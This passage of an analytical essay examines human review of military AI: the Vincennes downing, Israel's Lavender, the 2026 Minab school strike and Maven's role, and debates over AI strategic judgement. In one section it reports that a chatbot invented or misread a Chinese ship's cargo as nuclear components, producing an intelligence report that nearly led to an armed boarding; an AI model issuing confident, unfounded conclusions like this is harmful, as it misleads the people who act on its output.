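Crew members then reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship. The Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) found that Aegis had recorded the aircraft climbing steadily and had received only its civilian signal. The captain, William Rogers, fired two missiles at it, killing nearly 300 people. About seven minutes had passed since the cruiser first detected the aircraft, and Rogers had less than a minute to make the final decision.

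The crew had reasons to expect an attack. Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, and intelligence reports had warned of an attack over the Fourth of July weekend. Navy medical experts suggested that the sailor who kept reporting a descent was affected by "scenario fulfillment", in which his mind rejected data that didn't fit the attack he expected. The senior air-defence officer passed on his reports without checking the altitude on the screen in front of him, and later explained that he "reacted to people" he considered reliable. Three other crew members also believed the aircraft was descending, but investigators could not tell whether they had concluded this independently. One officer called out that it might be a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him.

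Kahn and colleagues overstate what Aegis did when they cite the case as an example of algorithm aversion, saying that the system correctly identified an airliner and the crew rejected its output. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote in the Department of Defense report that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify types of aircraft. The altitude and signal data were right, but people had to interpret them.

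According to *The Fog of War*, a US Navy history (Cox, 2018), the software also added to the confusion. Aegis had given Flight 655 a new track number and reassigned its old one to an American jet that was descending towards an aircraft carrier. When Rogers asked about the old number, his crew told him, accurately, that the track was descending. The captain of a nearby frigate, the USS Sides, saw Flight 655 climbing and concluded that it was an airliner. He kept this to himself because he assumed the Vincennes, with its more advanced radar, had better information. His reliance on Aegis was closer to automation bias, and it removed an independent check that might have saved the airliner.

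Petrov and the Vincennes crew both trusted their expectations over a machine. Petrov was right to expect no attack, but the crew mistakenly expected one. A general instruction to doubt the machine would have helped Petrov but not the air-defence officer on the Vincennes, who needed to look at his screen. Sometimes people do best by not intervening. F/A-18 pilots, for example, keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch because correcting the computer makes a crash more likely (Kahn, 2025, *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*).

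### The dispute over Lavender

The best-known dispute about human review concerns Lavender, Israel's tool for scoring suspected fighters in Gaza. According to Keating, the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine reported that military personnel often served as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender early in the war, despite evidence that it was wrong as much as 10% of the time. If reviewers caught none of those errors, as many as 100 of every 1,000 people approved as targets would have been misidentified.

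The Israeli military denied this account in 2024. It said that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people to attack, and that its rules required analysts to examine each target independently.

Kahn and colleagues, citing a December 2024 Washington Post investigation, say that early reports of operators having only seconds to decide on a strike were probably incorrect. They think Israel's use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that commanders had chosen to accept under the rules of engagement.

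This would make the threshold the main problem, rather than the review. The firing rule from the valley example allows a 10% chance of hitting the wrong person, which implies that hitting the wrong person is at most nine times as bad as hitting the right one is good, before counting any bystanders. Better reviewers could not correct that valuation, because they would be under orders to apply it.

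Both explanations can be true, because a lower threshold produces more names and leaves reviewers less time for each unless the military adds staff. If reviewers were careless, slower and more independent checks would help, but if commanders accepted too much risk, they would need to raise the threshold. Israel has not published how many names reviewers rejected or how many of those rejections were correct. Those figures would help to show which explanation matters more.

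## How false information passed human review in the 2026 Iran war

Outsiders cannot count the errors that Lavender's reviewers caught or missed, but journalists have traced two other errors through the American military almost step by step. Both happened during the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026, and neither involved an autonomous weapon. In the first, people approved a missile strike on a site that an old database entry listed as military, and the missiles hit a school. In the second, a chatbot misidentified a Chinese ship's cargo, and American forces were preparing to board the ship when officials found the mistake.

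Nearly all the public evidence on both comes from anonymous officials. As of late October 2026, the Pentagon still had not published its inquiry into the school strike.

### The strike on the school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School and its grounds in Minab, in southern Iran. A Tomahawk flies to coordinates that people have chosen, so the error came before the launch.

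Counts of the dead differ. A United Nations mission put the total at 157, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Erfan's *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026) cites totals from 150 to 175. The 123 in its title is a minimum from an investigation that Bloomberg published in September. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* gives an estimate of 120 children. If the UN total and Bloomberg's minimum are both right, no more than 34 of the dead were adults.

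### A label that nobody updated

American intelligence had classified the building as an Iranian naval facility. Livingstone reported that it had stood inside a naval compound until it was walled off sometime between 2013 and 2016. In 2019 an analyst noticed changes at the site and flagged them in a digital intelligence tool. But that tool had no link to the official database the military uses to develop targets, so the note never reached commanders. People reviewed the building several times, but no one corrected the entry. The Decoder takes this account from the Los Angeles Times, which had learned of the investigators' findings.

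The database at the centre of the system, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual input. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020. Some of the target data that American forces used in Syria in the mid-2010s was 10 or 20 years old. The Defense Intelligence Agency oversees both databases. When Bloomberg asked the agency about the flaws, a spokesperson referred only to the thorough work of its analysts.

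The New York Times reported that the satellite imagery was seven years old, but its age does not fully explain the mistake. Imagery from 2019 should have shown a wall that went up by 2016, and the analyst did notice changes that year. If these dates are right, the label was already out of date when the pictures were taken, and a careful look at them could have corrected it.

Using the entry as data in 2026 amounted to predicting that nothing had changed since someone wrote it. Suppose that 1% of the buildings in a database, an invented figure, change use each year. After *t* years, the share of labels still correct would be 0.99ᵗ. About 96 labels in every 1,000 would be wrong after ten years, and about 182 after twenty. Checking every entry once a year would keep that number at about 10 or fewer. Few of these changes would turn a military building into a school, but unless the database shows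 each entry's age, a commander cannot tell a month-old label from a twenty-year-old one.

### The checks before the strike

In the Semafor article *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) draws on interviews with former military leaders to describe the usual checks on targets. The compound would have been a "deliberate target", one the military selects in advance from intelligence and satellite images. It was probably on a list that the United States has compiled over decades. Central Command, which runs American forces in the Middle East, maintains the list, and military lawyers scrutinise it. Experts told Albergotti that the military would have removed the site from the list if anyone had identified it as a school.

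Reviewers would have looked at the targets again in the last 24 to 48 hours. A reviewer who noticed an anomaly would normally have asked for a check by computer vision software, which compares satellite images pixel by pixel for changes. It is unclear whether anyone asked for this check.

The software that is good at spotting small changes runs only after a person has spotted something odd. Someone who sees a military label and a picture that seems to match it has no reason to request that check. Legal review has a similar limit, because a lawyer who asks whether the military may attack a naval facility relies on someone else's statement that it is one.

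American doctrine also includes an optional step called "target vetting", which checks the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether it vetted them. If it skipped vetting, an obvious remedy is to make the step compulsory. It would be more worrying if Central Command did vet the targets, because a procedure designed to find bad intelligence would then have missed a school that Reuters found in Iranian business listings.

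### Maven and the 1,000 targets

Maven's role in the strike is harder to establish than the database's failure. Albergotti writes that the software can suggest targets and help staff rank them, and that it uses language models such as Anthropic's Claude to scan and summarise documents. But he says the military's AI is mostly designed to identify unknown or moving targets, and the Minab compound was a fixed site that analysts had already listed. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg later reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target.

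These accounts are compatible if Maven drew on the existing list, because software that ranks a list "recommends" the top entries even if it has identified none of them itself. In that case, Maven passed on an old label and gave it a priority, rather than making the kind of recognition error it made in the Philippines.

Much of the coverage gives a figure of 1,000 targets for the first day, but outlets differ on what it counts. The Decoder reported that Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets. Military Times, citing The Washington Post, reported that the software generated hundreds of strike coordinates and that the United States hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The Military Times account is more credible because it separates the two numbers and names its source, while The Decoder refers only to earlier reports. The 1,000 figure is therefore best read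 as the number of targets struck. The Wall Street Journal put the number hit over the first days at more than 3,000.

These figures show how heavy the load on reviewers was, but not how many of the struck targets the software had found, how many it had only ranked, and how many it was not used for at all. Hitting 1,000 targets in 24 hours means hitting one every 86 seconds on average, although analysts had studied many of the sites for years. At this volume, even a process that got 99.9% of its targets right would leave one wrong target on the first day.

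The Pentagon had also cut staff, and Erfan, whose newsletter openly opposes the Trump administration, writes that it had "gutted" the office responsible for protecting civilians. The Wall Street Journal warned that the mechanisms for human review of lethal decisions were underfunded. Neither report shows that anyone who lost a job would have caught this error, but people outside the targeting chain are among those more likely to ask what else is inside a compound.

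### Whether people or software were to blame

Albergotti reported on 18 March that human error led to the strike, and that critics who had blamed AI within days of it were wrong. Former military officials and people familiar with aspects of the bombing campaign blamed those who gather intelligence and study satellite photographs to build target lists. According to these sources, analysts missed changes in the imagery, and either missed public information about the school or failed to add it to the database. Albergotti argues that a simple internet search could have prevented the strike, and that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake because it can take in far more information than a system run by people.

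Six months later, Bloomberg's account had a different emphasis. Officials involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry told Bloomberg that flawed intelligence, outdated imagery, staffing cuts and over-reliance on AI had all contributed. *Pentagon probe finds ‘cascade of preventable failures’ behind US strike on Minab* (2026), from the Iranian state broadcaster PressTV, relayed the same findings.

Bloomberg's sources were better placed than Albergotti because they had worked on the inquiry. Albergotti was writing 18 days after the strike, and much of his article describes what would normally have happened. The sources' account is still partial, since outsiders can't read the inquiry or see how much weight it gives each cause. Some retellings also exaggerate their account. Erfan's headline says the Pentagon blamed AI, but his article lists over-reliance on AI as one of several causes.

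The two accounts disagree less than their headlines suggest. In both, the failure began with outdated information. Over-reliance on AI is also a human failing, a form of automation bias. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who founded Project Maven, warned about it in an interview with Albergotti, citing the risk of "short-circuiting critical human review". The accounts still disagree about whether officers would have checked the site more carefully if the software had not made planning so quick, and the published evidence doesn't settle that.

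Palantir has replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data, which is a fair response about the label. Sources briefed on the preliminary findings told CNN that Central Command had created the coordinates from outdated intelligence supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. But a company that combines many sources in one program also decides what its users see. The program could show the age of each entry or warn users when two sources disagree about a building. Better data would have prevented this strike, but a prominent warning that the entry was years old might have prevented it too.

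Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that they want more AI as a result. An automated check against public services such as Google Maps could flag suspicious targets for a person to examine. This is a good idea mainly because the maps are independent of the military's database. A clerk with a web browser could make the same comparison, but software would be faster. If it flagged 5% of 1,000 targets and each took half an hour to examine, the extra work would take 25 hours, or about one shift for three people. However, public maps are incomplete in many war zones, so a target that wasn't flagged could still be civilian. An enemy could also add false schools to the maps.

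AI was already in use on the day of the strike, but the school was still hit. Maven could draw on a language model that reads documents, and the military had software for comparing satellite images. It is unknown whether anyone used either on this site. Shanahan held commanders responsible, telling the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had nearly died out as a career field during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do the work.

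### The inquiries and the changes to targeting

According to people from the inquiry cited by PressTV, American officials knew within hours that their own forces were responsible. Erfan writes that President Trump nevertheless blamed Iran in public. In March more than 120 Democratic members of Congress wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth asking how extensively the military had used AI in its strikes on Iran and whether the Pentagon would investigate the attack as a possible war crime. Military Times identifies "did a human verify the accuracy of this target?" as a central question in the inquiries.

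An independent investigation began that month and interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. The article also cites CNN's reporting that the military had delayed a related review of the intelligence. In July, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported that members of Congress were pressing for the investigation's results.

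On 23 October David Petraeus, a retired general, said he believed that a human had made the final decision. He is probably right, since American doctrine leaves the decision to commanders and no report has suggested otherwise. But this was his belief, not a finding of the inquiry. Even if he is right, the decision may have been a poor one, because a commander can make the final choice with no information except a wrong label.

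EconoTimes reports that the UN mission found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. This finding is weaker than a court's verdict. It concerns the attack as a whole and does not settle whether Maven, the database or a particular officer was at fault.

Central Command has since changed its targeting procedures. Any such change should ensure that a note like the one from 2019 reaches the officer who approves a strike. Linking the analysts' tools to the target database would do this if somebody had to resolve each discrepancy before a strike went ahead, but an extra signature from someone who consults the same database would not. The Pentagon has also announced an initiative on AI agents, which The Decoder sees as a step towards using AI to catch such errors.

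### The false report about a Chinese ship

Unlike the wrong information in the Minab case, which was years old, the wrong information in the second case was new and came from a chatbot. Lillis and Cohen (2026) disclosed the episode in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, published by CNN on 18 September. It had happened that spring, during the war with Iran.

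An analyst at US Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence related to the manifest, or cargo list, of a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The chatbot reportedly combined public information with secret signals intelligence, such as intercepted communications, and concluded that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn this conclusion into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military. The familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis look like an ordinary intelligence product, according to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026).

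The military began to prepare an interception. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) quotes CNN's account, in which four people described the plans. Two of them said that armed personnel were preparing to board, and one of those two, along with another source, said that military aircraft were already in the air. Officials called off the operation just before it was due to start, after they looked more closely at the report and found that AI had helped generate it and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo.

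All of this rests on four anonymous sources. That is a respectable number for a secret operation, and their accounts seem to agree on the main sequence of events, but no document has appeared to support them. CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying. The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN, and Central Command had no immediate comment, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

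The cause of the chatbot's error is also uncertain. *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026), published in the Chinese state-linked Global Times, quotes a passage in which the technology site Ars Technica called the error a hallucination. The chatbot may have invented the components, or it may have given the most alarming explanation for an ambiguous item, such as an industrial pump, perhaps because of how the analyst had worded the question. An instruction to quote the line of the manifest behind each claim would quickly expose an invented item, but would help less with an ambiguous item that was on the manifest. CNN could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system, so the episode can't be matched to the error rate of any known model.

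### How one answer can look like several

Repeating a weak claim can make it look better supported than it is. As with the two sensors watching the 10,000 vehicles, a second assessment adds much confidence only if its errors are independent of the first's.

An officer reading the finished report could easily have thought that several independent sources agreed, because it drew on open sources and secret intercepts and a trained analyst had signed it. But if the identification came only from the chatbot, it had no independent confirmation. Using AI again to format the answer added no evidence, and it removed signs, such as a chatty tone or a missing reference, that might have made a reader suspicious.

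Human review did work here, although late. Officials had one ship to consider, time while the boarding was being prepared, and a clear view of the possible harm from a mistake, whereas the planners of the 28 February strikes had more than a thousand targets. The officials also checked the report against the underlying intelligence. In the Minab case, a reviewer who checked the official database would have found the same mistake there. The safeguards were sound if officials routinely make this check before any boarding, but the outcome owed a lot to luck if they made it only because someone happened to be suspicious.

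One of CNN's sources said that the report "almost started a war", but boarding the ship might have caused only a diplomatic crisis. In 1993 the United States wrongly accused a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. An inspection in Saudi Arabia found none, and the two countries quarrelled but did not fight. An armed boarding during a war would have been riskier than an inspection in port. People made the 1993 mistake without a chatbot, but a chatbot lets a single analyst produce a convincing report much faster.

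Neither case shows how common such errors are. The ship report became public after officials had caught the mistake, and the Minab error became impossible to hide because the missiles killed more than a hundred children. A strike on an empty warehouse with an equally old label would have attracted little attention, and a false report that nobody questioned might still be on file as true. To measure the error rate, the military would have to trace each claim in a random sample of AI-assisted reports back to its source. CNN found that American commands and intelligence agencies use different AI systems with different safety procedures and have no single standard for verifying their output.

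## Arguments that AI cannot exercise strategic judgement

Even if the chatbot had been right about the Chinese ship's cargo, officials would still have had to decide whether stopping the ship was worth the risk of a clash with China. Several writers argue that AI could not reliably make a decision like that. Some of their arguments have held up much better than others as the software has improved.

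### An ambiguous attack on a warship

In a hypothetical case, an explosion at night tears open a destroyer's hull and kills twelve sailors. The ship was in a strait where its country and another have been quarrelling for weeks, and nobody claims responsibility. The president of the ship's country must decide whether to bomb the other country's nearest naval base.

Her staff consider three explanations. The other government may have ordered an attack, the ship may have hit a mine left over from an old war, or a militia may have caused the explosion to start a war. Before seeing any intelligence, the staff put the chances at 30%, 60% and 10%. They then learn that a small submarine left the base two hours before the explosion. They estimate that the chance of such a departure was 80% if the government ordered an attack and 20% if it did not. Multiplying the first starting chance by 80% and the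 other two by 20% gives 0.24, 0.12 and 0.02. Dividing each by their sum, 0.38, gives new chances of 63%, 32% and 5%.

All of this is prediction, including coming up with the explanations. If the cause was a fire in the ship's magazine, all three percentages are meaningless. Something like this probably happened in 1898, when a US Navy court blamed a mine for sinking the battleship *Maine* in Havana and the United States went to war with Spain a few weeks later. A study led by Admiral Hyman Rickover concluded in 1976 that the likely cause was a coal fire on board.

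Whether 63% is high enough to justify bombing is a judgement. Under the valley officer's rule, the president should bomb only if the probability of guilt, *p*, is greater than *C* / (*B* + *C*), where *B* is the value of hitting a guilty government and *C* is the harm of hitting an innocent one. At 63%, the president should bomb only if *C* is less than about 1.7 times *B*.

She could also wait. Suppose an inquiry would establish the cause within two days, and a justified strike would then have a value of *D*. On average, waiting is worth 0.63*D* and bombing now is worth 0.63*B* − 0.37*C*. Even if she sets *C* as low as *B*, bombing now is worth only 0.26*B*, so waiting is better if *D* is more than 41% of *B*. How much value a strike loses in two days depends partly on whether the other side will mistake delay for weakness, which is a prediction, and on how much she minds looking weak, which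 is a judgement.

| Question | Type | What would help to answer it |
|---|---|---|
| What caused the explosion? | Prediction | Divers, fragments, intercepted messages |
| Would the other side answer a strike by closing the strait? | Prediction | Its forces, its past behaviour, its leaders' position at home |
| How sure must the president be before she strikes? | Judgement | A view of how bad a mistaken attack would be |
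| Is an open strait worth a war? | Judgement | A view of the country's aims, which its politicians dispute |

Predicting how the other side will react can matter more than identifying the attacker. James Johnson, who writes on AI and nuclear strategy, imagined a crisis over Taiwan in 2027 for the European Leadership Network. Chinese drones that have lost contact with their controllers attack an American aircraft carrier. The Pentagon responds by authorising a limited strike on a naval base that also houses China's nuclear-armed submarines. Beijing interprets this as an attack on its nuclear deterrent, strikes American bases and detonates a nuclear weapon high above the sea near Hawaii. Although Johnson presents the scenario as a warning about AI in command, people made the decisions that turned the first attack into a nuclear crisis. They knew who had attacked them but failed to foresee how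 the other side would interpret their response.

### Whether people can state their values in advance

Questions such as whether an open strait is worth a war depend on people's values. Goldfarb and Lindsay argue that software can apply those values only if people have stated them, and that in war nobody can state them fully beforehand. They conclude that people must keep making judgements as the war goes on.

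One obstacle is the number of possible situations. The Living Library's *Prediction, Judgment and Complexity* summarises a model of this problem by Goldfarb and two other economists, Ajay Agrawal and Joshua Gans. In the model, someone chooses between a safe action, which has the same payoff in every situation, and a risky one, whose payoff varies. They have to think about each situation to work out the risky action's payoff in it. If twenty yes-or-no facts mattered to the president's decision, there would be 2²⁰, or about a million, situations. A staff that spent one minute on each would have to work for two years without a break.

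In practice, people assign values through general instructions rather than one situation at a time. An instruction such as "do not strike unless you are nearly certain, and never near a hospital" covers most of the million situations. Current language models can apply a written principle to a case that its author did not anticipate, so the number of situations is a smaller obstacle than it was in 2020.

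Changing aims are a harder problem. In a Carnegie Council podcast (2021), Kenneth Payne, a scholar of strategy at King's College London, said that commanders do not always know precisely what they want a machine to do and that they change their minds as the fighting unfolds. They would then need a way to update the instructions of a system already in battle.

Lindsay (2024), in *The More Dismal Science*, uses political scientists' bargaining theory of why wars start to show where strategic decisions depend on values. Suppose two countries dispute territory worth 100 to each. The first has a 60% chance of winning a war, and fighting would cost each side 10. The first country can expect 50 from a war (60 − 10) and the second 30 (40 − 10), so both would prefer any deal that gives the first between 50 and 70. But the first country can only guess at the other's costs and resolve. If it demands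 more, it may get a better deal, but it also risks war more. Software could estimate the risk for each demand, but Lindsay says that AI cannot judge how much risk to accept, which the theory takes as given.

One reply, quoted in *AIs, predictions and judgment*, is that software may become so good at predicting what a person would do that the person no longer has to do it. This is plausible for small matters. Lindsay (2023), in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, writes that a weather program cannot decide whether someone should carry an umbrella, because that depends on how much the person minds getting wet. But software with records of that person's last hundred walks in the rain could make a good guess. A president has no such record of decisions about attacks on warships, and she may not have a preference to predict until she has thought about the attack in question. Payne included "What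 do I want, even?" among the questions that strategists have to answer.

Software can now rank outcomes. A chatbot asked whether to bomb a base will weigh lives, alliances and shipping, then recommend an answer, though no fact about the world makes its ranking the right one for a country. The president's own ranking is no more factual, but voters gave her the authority to act on it and can remove her if they dislike the result. Better models do not change this, so the argument from values is the least likely to be weakened by technical progress. However, it is more about who is entitled to decide than about what AI can do.

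### Few wars and adaptable enemies

The argument from data is that AI's predictions should be unreliable in strategy, where they matter most. Machine learning predicts well when it has many past cases that resemble the new one, but wars are few and unlike one another. An enemy who learns which problems the software can solve will also create different ones.

If the president's staff found 30 seemingly comparable earlier attacks on warships, and nine had led to war, their best estimate of the risk would be 30%. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 17% to 48%. Even this range is valid only if a torpedo attack in 1904 and a drone attack in 2026 belong to the same category.

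Lindsay's 2023 article also raises a problem with the cases themselves. In bargaining theory, well-informed governments prefer a deal to a war, so the outbreak of a war is evidence that at least one side misjudged the other's strength or resolve. Past wars are therefore largely cases in which at least one government predicted wrongly.

In *Warbots*, Salisbury (2021) reports that the Soviet intelligence service, the KGB, developed a computer model called VRYAN to warn of an American nuclear attack, using data on more than 40,000 measures. With no past attack to check them against, the KGB could not know which measures mattered, so the model could do little more than add up its designers' assumptions.

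Enemies make the data problem worse. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect them to respond to better intelligence with more disinformation, and to better targeting by making targets morally harder to attack. If software follows strict rules of engagement, enemies will try to change the norms behind those rules. They will also try to divide the alliances and societies that supply the judgement. In the strait, for example, the other government might move civilians onto the base or release a forged video of the destroyer laying mines.

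But human leaders have the same scarce data. In August 1964, American officials relied on confused radar and sonar reports of a North Vietnamese attack on two destroyers in the Gulf of Tonkin. The attack almost certainly never happened. President Lyndon Johnson ordered air strikes within hours, and Congress authorised the use of force three days later.

The argument shows that people are better strategists than AI only if people learn more from a few cases than software does. This was clearly true of the Maven algorithms that needed 10,000 images to recognise one kind of object. It is less clear for language models, which train on histories, memoirs and diplomatic records and can draw on disputes far removed from war. People do have the advantage of feeling fear and pride themselves. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) notes that Payne thinks machines reason about war differently from people because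 they lack bodies and emotions, but that he says this can be for better or for worse.

Deceptive enemies are also a problem for both people and software. They may be worse for software, because an enemy who obtains a copy of a model can privately test thousands of tricks on it, which isn't possible with a human leader such as a president. However, Keith Dear, a Royal Air Force officer, warned in an interview republished as Addington Word's *Artificial intelligence ‘could be worth a thousand Napoleons’ to the military* (2020) that people are predictable, and that AI could find the weaknesses in a military's decision-making, or in an individual commander, faster than human analysts could.

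Better models weaken but do not remove the argument that AI has too little data to exercise strategic judgement. They need fewer examples of each task, but they cannot provide data from wars that have not been fought, and a capable enemy will probably have good models too.

### Induction and abduction

*We'll Never Have a Model of an AI Major-General* (Hunter and Bowen, 2023) makes the most sweeping argument, and distinguishes between three kinds of inference. Deduction applies a general rule to a case. If every submarine of a certain class carries torpedoes, and this submarine belongs to the class, it carries torpedoes. Induction generalises from past cases. If the last forty submarines to leave a base at night went on patrol, the next one probably will too. Abduction starts from a surprising fact, such as a hole in a destroyer, and infers the best explanation for it. *Awareness* describes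 abduction as reasoning from a small set of significant facts, as doctors do when diagnosing a patient and detectives do when investigating a crime.

Hunter and Bowen's argument has three premises and a conclusion:

- War demands decisions based on abduction.
- Machine learning relies on induction.
- Induction cannot take the place of abduction.
- Therefore, more data or computing power cannot solve the problem of AI's limited use in command.

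Hunter and Bowen's conclusion covers tactics as well as strategy. Two other sceptics had denied that the Go program AlphaGo was evidence about strategy, but seemed to allow AI some tactical skill. Hunter and Bowen call that position "not pessimistic enough".

These arguments draw their view of war from the Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz. In *On War*, the exceptional commander acts decisively on poor information, amid danger and chaos. Clausewitz called one part of this gift *coup d'oeil*, or "glance", which Rapin (2024) interprets as an extraordinary form of intuition, distinct from ordinary skill in judging. Clausewitz also warned that a commander who has to fall back on talent will find himself "outside the model and in conflict with it". His contemporary Antoine-Henri Jomini saw war more as a science. According to *Reinforcement Learning for decision support in defense and security*,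 American doctrine follows Jomini and German doctrine follows Clausewitz. If Clausewitz is right that great commanders have a rare gift, most human commanders lack it too.

#### Chess, Go and undecidable games

Hunter and Bowen reject AI's victories in games as evidence about war, though people who expect AI to take on command often cite them. Computer scientists have used chess as a test since Claude Shannon analysed it in the mid-twentieth century. *Computers and chess masters* explains that he proposed searching exhaustively through possible moves, while people concentrate on a few promising ones. In chess and Go, unlike in war, both players see the whole board, the rules never change, and everyone agrees on what counts as winning. A program can therefore play millions of games against itself and learn from real results, whereas a simulated war can only produce results that its designers'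 assumptions allow.

Hunter and Bowen also cite news that an amateur beat a leading Go program in 2023 with an unusual encircling tactic that the program failed to detect. The win supports the idea that an opponent can beat a machine by changing the problem, but it was not due to human insight alone, because another computer program had found the tactic. They also note Goldfarb and Lindsay's doubts about a simulated dogfight in which AI beat an F-16 pilot. The AI had adapted so closely to complex opponents that a simpler threat fooled it.

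Hunter and Bowen describe undecidability as the biggest hurdle for AI. A problem is undecidable if no procedure can give the right answer in every case. They cite a proof that determining the winner from some positions in the card game Magic: The Gathering is undecidable. If a card game can be undecidable, war presumably can be too. But the limit applies to any procedure, and nobody has shown that human generals are exempt. People also play Magic well without being able to solve every position. The proof rules out a procedure that calculates strategy perfectly, but it does not show that people are better strategists than machines.

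#### Evidence from newer systems

AI systems have recently found previously unreported software flaws, which is hard to reconcile with a sharp divide between machine learning and abduction. Finding such a flaw typically means noticing that a program responds oddly, thinking of a flaw that would explain the response, and testing that idea, which amounts to abduction.

AI systems have also become much better at unfamiliar reasoning puzzles. In ARC-AGI-2, a test launched in 2025, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The leading models solved only a few per cent of the puzzles at first, but within about a year the best solved most of them.

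A defender of Hunter and Bowen could say that these models only appear to perform abduction. Erik Larson, whose book Hunter and Bowen draw on, made this objection to earlier systems. In TechTalks' *Abductive inference*, he dismisses attempts from the 1980s and 1990s as a form of deduction and later probability networks as "abduction in name only". But if the answers are good, a naval staff that needs the cause of an explosion has no reason to care whether the method counts as abduction. Theorists also disagree about the label. *The Incalculability of the Generated Text* reports the philosopher Luciana Parisi's claim that machine learning relies on both abduction and induction.

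The inference from how a system learned to what it can do is also weak. Natural selection does not reason, yet it produced people who do. Hunter and Bowen were writing about "narrow AI", and might say that the models of 2026 are no longer narrow. But those models are still products of machine learning, and their makers improved them largely by adding data and computing power, which Hunter and Bowen said could not solve the problem.

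These results show much less about command. A model searching for a software flaw can test a guess quickly and try another if it is wrong, and each puzzle has a single correct answer. The president has only one explosion to explain, and bombing the other government's base would not test whether that government was responsible. Divers may eventually discover what made the hole, but people may never agree on whether a strike was wise. Historians still argue about the decisions that European governments made in July 1914.

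The claim that AI cannot explain a novel situation no longer seems tenable, but its explanations may still be unreliable when nobody can check them in time.

### Stable rules and wartime disorder

In his 2023 article, Lindsay argues that AI's performance depends on institutions, the shared rules that let people cooperate. AI works well in business because contracts, courts and technical standards produce reliable data and settled expectations. War breaks out where such rules are weak, and opponents in war lie, cheat and steal. Lindsay therefore expects AI to perform worse in war than it has in business, except in the parts of war that most resemble peacetime administration.

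Lindsay checks this against eight conditions that the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell listed in 2017 for tasks that suit machine learning. He finds nearly all of them hard to meet in war. Some of the conditions matter less for the general-purpose models that have appeared since.

| Condition | Lindsay on war | How much newer models help |
|---|---|---|
| Well-defined inputs and outputs | Hundreds of factors interact | Somewhat: they accept loosely worded questions |
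| Large sets of examples | Every war has unique episodes | Somewhat: they need fewer examples of each task |
| Clear goals and feedback | Goals are ambiguous, disputed and changing | Little |
| No long reasoning from background knowledge | Most command decisions depend on it | A great deal |
| No need for a detailed explanation | Officers must justify decisions, sometimes in court | Somewhat: they write explanations, which may not show how they reached the answer |
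| Tolerance for error | Easier to meet, but not in nuclear operations | Somewhat: they make fewer errors |
| A task that changes slowly | Change is constant | Somewhat: users can give them new information |
| No physical skill | Fighting is physically demanding | Hardly relevant to strategic decisions |

Lindsay's historical example is the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan to shoot down Soviet missiles automatically. David Parnas, a computer scientist, resigned from its computing panel and published his reasons in 1985. He argued that engineers would have to make assumptions about enemy weapons and decoys that the enemy could change on the day of battle, and that they could never test the software under realistic conditions. Programmers had fixed military software in the field during the Vietnam War, but a missile war would last only 30 to 90 minutes. Parnas also doubted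 that proving the software correct would mean much, since nobody could specify what it had to do.

This objection is even stronger for strategy. Engineers can at least define success for a missile, which either hits its target or misses, but no specification defines the right response to the explosion in the strait. An AI system could prove a thousand theorems correctly, and there could still be no way to prove that its advice to bomb the base was correct.

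Lindsay admits that peace and war differ only in degree. Geography, shared infrastructure, law and habit constrain even enemies, and armies have many standard procedures. He expects automation to do best in logistics, personnel and intelligence analysis. But presidents also make strategic decisions in offices, from briefing papers and lists of options that a language model can easily draft. His argument is a good reason to expect disappointing results from automated strategy, but it does not prove that it is impossible.

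### Human commanders and mixed teams

AI looks worse when compared with Clausewitz's ideal commander than with actual commanders. Dear, in *Artificial Intelligence and Decision-Making* (2019), expects machines to outperform people in so many areas that people will have to take themselves out of the loop. He also expects some of the machines' advice to be correct but hard to explain. This is a good reply to anyone who assumes that human commanders are reliable, but Goldfarb and Lindsay do not assume this, since they cite a large body of psychological research on poor human judgement.

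Dear's argument is strongest where performance can be scored, as in a dogfight. Outperforming a president at choosing war aims is harder to define. Dear's phrase "a thousand Napoleons" illustrates the difficulty. Napoleon won most of his battles but lost his empire after invading Russia, and a thousand generals with his talents would not necessarily have chosen better wars.

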